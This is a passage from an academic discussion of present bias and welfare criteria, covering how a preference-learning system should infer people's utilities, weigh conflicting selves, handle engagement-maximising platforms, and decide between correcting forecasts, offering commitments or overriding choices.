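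There is weaker evidence that people apply what they learn about their present bias to less similar situations. Heidhues and colleagues argue that if people did this easily, adults would not be naive in unfamiliar situations, but most studies find that they are. In their model, a dieter learns that the cravings on one diet are too strong, and then expects the next diet to work. Cerrone and colleagues found only a weak correlation between how well people foresaw their impatience about work and about money. Ali notes that someone may know that they procrastinate but misjudge how easily they could become addicted to a drug.

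People do not seem to learn much about their own present bias from watching others either. Fedyk's participants expected more present bias in others than in themselves. If they had expected as much in themselves, most of their naivety would have disappeared.

### Mistaking self-knowledge for a change in utilities

If people do learn about their bias, inferring their preferences with β̂ held fixed can lead to wrong conclusions about what they want. In Skalse and Abate's gym example, buying a membership has a utility of −1, exercising −16 and the results of exercising +30, with β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Suppose someone is naive in the first year, so they buy a membership and don't use it. By the second year they know their bias and don't buy one.

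The table shows what a learner that knows everything except the value of the results would infer.

| | Observed behavior | If β̂ stays at 1 | If β̂ falls to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | buys, doesn't exercise | between 18 and 32 | between 18 and 32 |
| Year 2 | doesn't buy | below 18 | below 32 |

The learner with a fixed β̂ infers that the person has lost interest in the results of exercise. If it also assumes constant utilities, no value fits both years, and a softmax version would give an intermediate estimate of about 18 and treat the person's new self-knowledge as noise. The true value was 30 throughout, and the person could now use help committing to exercise.

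To avoid this mistake, we can add a step to the observation model, so that the person updates β̂ before forecasting and choosing. One simple version is

β̂(n) = [k·β̂(0) + n·β] / (k + n),

where n is the number of past occasions on which the person was free to give in, and k is how many such occasions their initial belief counts for. A very large k gives the usual fixed β̂, and a small one gives rapid learning. Occasions on which the person was fully bound do not count toward n, because in Ali's model they teach the person nothing.

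With k = 2 and an initial β̂ of 1, β̂ falls to 0.75 after two occasions. But in this gym example the person keeps buying memberships until β̂ drops below 16/30 (about 0.53), which takes more than 28 occasions. If each membership offers one chance to exercise, they will waste more than two dozen memberships. If it offers a chance every day, they could learn enough in about a month. The learner should therefore count how many opportunities to lapse the person has had rather than how many years have passed.

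We can allow for people who never fully learn by replacing β in the formula with a higher value at which β̂ eventually settles. For people like the drinker, the learner should instead keep β̂ fixed and let the person's beliefs about their own tastes and effort change. Each version adds parameters, and the choices alone may not show which version is right. The person might have skipped the second membership because they valued the results less, because they had learned about their bias, or because they had wrongly concluded that exercise takes more than 30 units of effort.

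Asking the same questions every year would help. In the second year, the learner could offer a membership that binds the person to exercise. Someone who has learned about their bias values this at −1 + 0.5 × (30 − 16) = 6 and accepts. Someone who no longer cares enough about the results, or who overestimates the effort, refuses. The learner could tell these two apart by asking how much effort they expect exercise to take and comparing the answer with what they report just after a workout.

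## Which self's utility should count

Suppose a learner has correctly inferred a person's utilities, β, and β̂, and its restrictions on the utilities have removed the ambiguity Skalse and Abate describe. It can predict what the person will do, but it still can't determine what to do for them, because what they want depends on when we ask.

The cinema example, with films worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 and β = 1/2, shows where their preferences diverge.

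| Judged by | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person without present bias | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| The person in week 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| The person in week 2 | past | 5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| The person in week 3 | past | past | 8 | 6.5 |

Someone with a coupon wants to see the film with the highest number, which is the fourth film in every row except the last, where it is the third. Someone with a report to write wants to miss the film with the lowest number, which is a different film in every row. Without present bias, they would write the report in week 1. With present bias, in week 1 they want to write it in week 2, in week 2 they want to write it in week 3, and in week 3 they want to write it in week 4.

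### Taking the long view

O'Donoghue and Rabin judge welfare by the first row. They imagine a period before week 1 in which the person has nothing to decide and weighs all later periods equally. By this long-run criterion, the naif with a coupon loses 5 units by seeing the third film, and the sophisticate loses 10 by seeing the first. With the report, the naif loses 10 and the sophisticate loses 2.

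O'Donoghue and Rabin argue that present bias usually describes a self-control problem, in which people pursue immediate gratification day after day in ways they would never choose in advance. They acknowledge in their later survey that economists have not agreed on a welfare criterion, but they conjecture that long-run utility will prove to be the best single one.

The weak point is the assumption that people judge better from a distance. The imaginary person in the period before week 1 never has to give anything up immediately. Asking people which of their conflicting choices to respect wouldn't settle the matter because, as Bernheim and Rangel (2009) point out in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, people would have to answer at some particular time. An answer given in advance is just another choice made from a distance.

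### Requiring every self to agree

The Pareto criterion is less partial to any one self, because it ranks one outcome above another only if at least one self prefers it and no self prefers the other. We assume for now that each self ignores films whose dates have passed.

By this standard, seeing the fourth film is better than seeing the first, so the sophisticate uses the coupon badly. The standard does not rank the fourth film against the third, which the naif sees, because the person in week 3 prefers the third. With the report, the naif chooses badly, since every self would rather have written it in week 1 than in week 4. The standard cannot rank week 1 against week 2, when the sophisticate writes it. O'Donoghue and Rabin find that this pattern holds generally. Sophisticates always choose a Pareto-optimal plan when costs are immediate, and naifs always do when rewards are immediate, but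 sophisticates may not when rewards are immediate, and naifs may not when costs are.

O'Donoghue and Rabin object that a single self can block a ranking that nearly all the others support. The assumption about the past is also a problem. Even if the fourth film were worth only 1 and the person had no present bias, waiting for it would still be Pareto-optimal, because in week 4 they would otherwise have no film to look forward to. We cannot measure people's preferences about the past to replace this assumption, because nobody can choose what they did last week.

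Naik and Reck (2024), in *Intrapersonal Utility Comparisons as Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, add up the selves' utilities as a planner might add up those of different people. In their version, each self counts its own week in full and every other week, past or future, at β. The fourth film is worth 13 to the week-4 self and 6.5 to each of the other three, or 32.5 in total. The third film totals 8 + 3 × 4 = 20. Every film's total is 2.5 times its original value, so giving the four selves equal weight produces the long-run ranking without assuming that present bias is a mistake.

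This is the best recent argument for the long-run criterion, but it depends on β being the same in every period. If people are present-biased only when young, equal weights favor what they enjoy when young, and the planner has to decide whether that is right. The argument also requires the selves' utilities to be comparable, and it depends on an assumption about how people value the past, which cannot be tested by observing their choices. Naik and Reck accept that any method of choosing the weights involves untestable judgments of this kind.

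### Counting choices instead of selves

Bernheim and Rangel judge welfare without dividing a person into selves. They count one option as better than another if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. They respect all choices unless there is an independent reason to discount some.

This criterion ranks very few options when applied to every choice a sophisticate might make. In week 1, a sophisticate with a coupon would reserve a seat at the fourth film if they could, but goes to the first film if they cannot. These choices conflict, so the criterion does not rank the first and fourth films. If we consider only choices from week 1 onward, it ranks just one pair, putting the first film above the second, while the long-run criterion puts the second above the first. If we also include choices made a week earlier, when the person would have preferred the second film, the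 criterion no longer ranks any pair.

Bernheim and Rangel therefore look for choices to disregard. They would drop choices people make when they misunderstand their options, as when American visitors to Britain look the wrong way before crossing the road. They also consider dropping decisions people make in stages and keeping only those that settle the whole plan at once. For someone spreading a fixed budget over time, the best plan is then the one they prefer in the first period. This is close to the long-run criterion if the first period is short. In the report-writing example, where a period is a week, the same rule would have the person write in week 2 instead of week 1.

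### Whether a true preference exists

The long-run criterion treats β as an error that hides what the person really wants. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bernheim (2008) lists several other explanations that fit quasi-hyperbolic choices equally well.

In one of them, the person truly discounts the future by βδ every period, and anxiety about distant prospects makes them give those prospects too much weight. The four films in the coupon example are then worth 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.625 in week 1, so the first film is the best and the sophisticate who sees it makes no mistake. In another, a patient planner bargains with a doer who cares only about the present, and β measures the planner's bargaining power. Bernheim notes that the two could equally be spouses, in which case the long-run criterion would give one spouse no weight.

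The anxiety account is hard to believe because it would give almost no weight to utility a year away, which is also why a low δ is a poor explanation of impatience. But the choices themselves fit both accounts, so anyone who builds a learner that uses the long-run criterion has to defend it with arguments like this one, about what people plausibly care about.

The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer offer another account, in which people care about the options they face as well as the one they pick, because temptation is unpleasant. In their writing on method, they go further and treat welfare as simply what a person would choose, so there is no hidden preference that choices could fail to reflect.

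Robert Sugden, writing with Gerardo Infante and Guilhem Lecouteux, reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. They object that economists who correct for biases imagine a perfectly rational agent inside each person, and they see no evidence that such an agent exists. Sugden's alternative is to value people's opportunities, whether or not their preferences are consistent. An open coupon then gives a person more opportunity than a fixed ticket to the fourth film, although a sophisticate would give up as much as 3.5 units for the ticket. The chance to buy such a ticket would also count as an opportunity, so this view does not rule out commitment devices.

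Naik and Reck reply that a planner can act without knowing which preference is the true one. They assume that some of the person's choices reveal what the person should choose, but allow that we may never find out which choices do. The planner can then weight each candidate preference by the probability that it is the true one, or judge each policy by the worst plausible case. This answers someone who doubts that we can identify the true preference, but not someone who thinks there is none, because the planner would then have nothing to assign probabilities to.

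### A false forecast is a different mistake

All of these disputes concern β. A wrong β̂ is a false belief whichever self's utility we count. Naifs who buy a gym membership instead of going home think they will get fit, but they will waste the fee. Bernheim and Rangel include wrong forecasts among their reasons for discounting a choice, so their approach can set aside the naif's purchase without taking a position on present bias.

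The table shows how much it would help to correct only the forecast. It gives long-run utility in three tasks from earlier sections, leaving out the fixed reward for the report. In Skalse and Abate's gym task, joining has a utility of −1, exercising −16 and the results +30.

| Task | Naive | Forecast corrected | Present bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gym membership | −1 | 0 | 13 |
| Report | −13 | −5 | −3 |
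| Coupon | 8 | 3 | 13 |

In the report example, the false forecast causes 8 of the 10 units of loss. In the membership example, it causes only 1 of the 14 units, because a person who foresaw that they wouldn't exercise would save the fee but still not exercise.

With the coupon, correcting the forecast harms the person. They learn that they would not hold out for the fourth film, so they settle for the first instead of the third. This leaves them worse off by the long-run criterion and also by their own preferences in week 1, when they value the third film at 4 and the first at 3. A learner designed to improve the person's welfare therefore shouldn't automatically correct every false belief as soon as it finds one. If the learner also offers a reserved seat at the fourth film, the correction helps, because it gives the person a reason to accept the seat.

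The claim that β̂ is wrong can thus justify giving people information and offering them commitments along with it, but not stopping someone who knows their own β and acts on it.

### How badly a slight bias can hurt

O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that the choice of criterion can matter a lot even when β is close to 1, depending on whether the person is naive and on the kind of task. They consider a task that the person does exactly once, with rewards and costs between 0 and some limit X. The largest possible loss in long-run utility is 2X, the difference between gaining X at no cost and incurring a cost of X for no reward. The table shows the worst-case loss as β approaches 1.

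| | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate costs | stays at 2X | shrinks to 0 |
| Immediate rewards | shrinks to 0 | stays at 2X |

Suppose β = 0.95 and a chore takes 1 unit of effort in week 1, growing by 5 percent a week until a deadline in week 100. Waiting a week always looks slightly better than acting, because 0.95 × 1.05 is just below 1. A naif therefore waits until the deadline, when the chore takes about 125 units. A sophisticate would never knowingly wait two weeks, since 0.95 × 1.05² is more than 1, and so does the chore for at most 1.05 units of effort.

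Now suppose the same numbers are the values of a treat that the person can have only once. In week 99, a sophisticate would take it instead of waiting for week 100. Knowing this, they would take it in week 98, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier week, so they take it in week 1, when it is worth 1. A naif believes they can wait for the best week, so they take the treat early only if it is worth at least 95 percent of its highest value. They take it in week 99, when it is worth about 119, instead of in week 100, when it would be worth 125.

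These are worst cases. O'Donoghue and Rabin suspect that a little uncertainty about one's own β might interrupt the sophisticate's backward reasoning. The limit X also matters, because without it a single slightly biased decision can be disastrous. But given the theorem, a learner can't infer from a β of 0.95 that the person needs no help. The cases of concern are naifs who have chores and sophisticates who have treats.

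### A platform that wants its users to be happy

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, study a system that acts on inferred preferences. Their platform wants to make its users happy, but observes only how long they stay. Each user combines a forward-looking "system 2" with an impulsive "system 1." System 2 gets an average value of v from each item, such as a post or a video, and after each one remains interested with probability q. Every item also takes time that would be worth W elsewhere. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1, and the user moves on to the next item without deciding to. Once system 2 has lost interest, further items only waste time. On average, a visit therefore gives

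utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − p·W/(1 − p)

number of items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p).

Suppose W = 1, and the platform tries three changes to its content.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per visit | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Padded out | 1.5 | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Hard to stop | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |

All three changes lengthen the average visit from 5 items to 9, but only one makes users happier. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the content that keeps users on the platform longest is worse for them than the best available content, it must be either harder to stop consuming or, like the padded content, interesting for longer but less valuable per item.

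If the platform raises p further, to 6/7, a visit has a utility of −1. System 2 is sophisticated in this model, so the user foresees this and quits. The platform therefore sees visits get longer as p rises, and then stop. A naive user, whom the model leaves out, would expect to stop after 5 items and get a utility of 5, so they would keep coming back and lose 1 unit of utility each time. The platform would take their 11-item visits as a sign of success.

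Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users how long they want to stay. If a user wants to watch 5 items but watches 9, the difference of 4 implies that p is 0.8. The platform shouldn't simply minimize this difference, because it is also zero for a user who never visits.

The platform can also insert breaks. Suppose a break has no value, does not appeal to system 1 and leaves system 2's interest unchanged. If one item in ten is a break, the utility of the hard-to-stop content rises from 1 to about 1.9. The same breaks would lower the utility of the original content from 5 to about 4.4, so the platform needs to know which kind of content it has.

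These results count only system 2's preferences, which Kleinberg and colleagues take to be the user's actual preferences. If we also counted system 1's enjoyment of the four extra items, at 1 unit each, the content that is hard to stop consuming would be as good as the original. A platform that adopts this model is therefore choosing to leave system 1's enjoyment out of the user's utility.

### Correcting a forecast, offering commitment or overriding a choice

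A system that acts for someone should be very reluctant to override a choice. Suppose a person stays home from the gym on a day when exercising would take 16 units of effort. They may have a β of 0.5 and expect a benefit of 30, or have no present bias and expect a benefit of 15. Either way, going is worth −1 to them today, so we cannot tell from the choice which explanation is right.

If the system makes them go, they gain 14 units by the long-run criterion if the first explanation is right, and lose 1 if the second is. A system that maximized expected utility would therefore override the choice if it thought the first explanation at least 7 percent likely. That threshold is uncomfortably low, because the potential gain is so large only if we assume the person is biased, and Heidhues and Strack showed how easily an unbiased person can appear strongly biased. A system that judged by the worst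 plausible case, as in one of Naik and Reck's proposals, would leave the person alone.

The system could instead ask a week earlier whether the person wants to exercise on that day. Someone with a β of 0.5 values the session at 0.5 × (30 − 16) = 7 and says yes. Someone with no present bias values it at −1 and says no. The system learns which explanation is right, and the person makes the decision. This works for naifs as well as sophisticates.

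The system still has to decide what to do if the person changes their mind on the day. A partial commitment, like the deposit in the earlier exercise example, lets the person stay home on days when the effort is too great. The person could agree in advance to an immediate penalty of 15 units for staying home. With a β of 0.5, they would then go whenever the effort was below 0.5 × 30 + 15 = 30, which matches the long-run criterion.

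Being overruled may also affect people directly. Bernheim gives the example of a person who splits a prize equally with a partner to avoid guilt, but would be happier if someone else gave them the whole prize. Similarly, a person who exercises out of guilt might be relieved if a system cancelled the session, but their choices would never reveal this. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* proposes asking people what mental states they expect from each option, and using their choices to estimate how much they care about each state. A system could use this method to compare choosing for someone with letting them choose.

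Sunstein (2020), in an article also called *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, recommends that regulators presume in favor of people's choices. For present bias, a system could follow this by correcting a person's forecasts about chores, offering a commitment whenever it corrects a forecast about a treat, and enforcing only what the person agreed to in advance. An override without prior agreement is easiest to defend when the person has a false belief and there is no time to correct it. For example, we can pull the American visitor back from the road without deciding which of their selves to serve.
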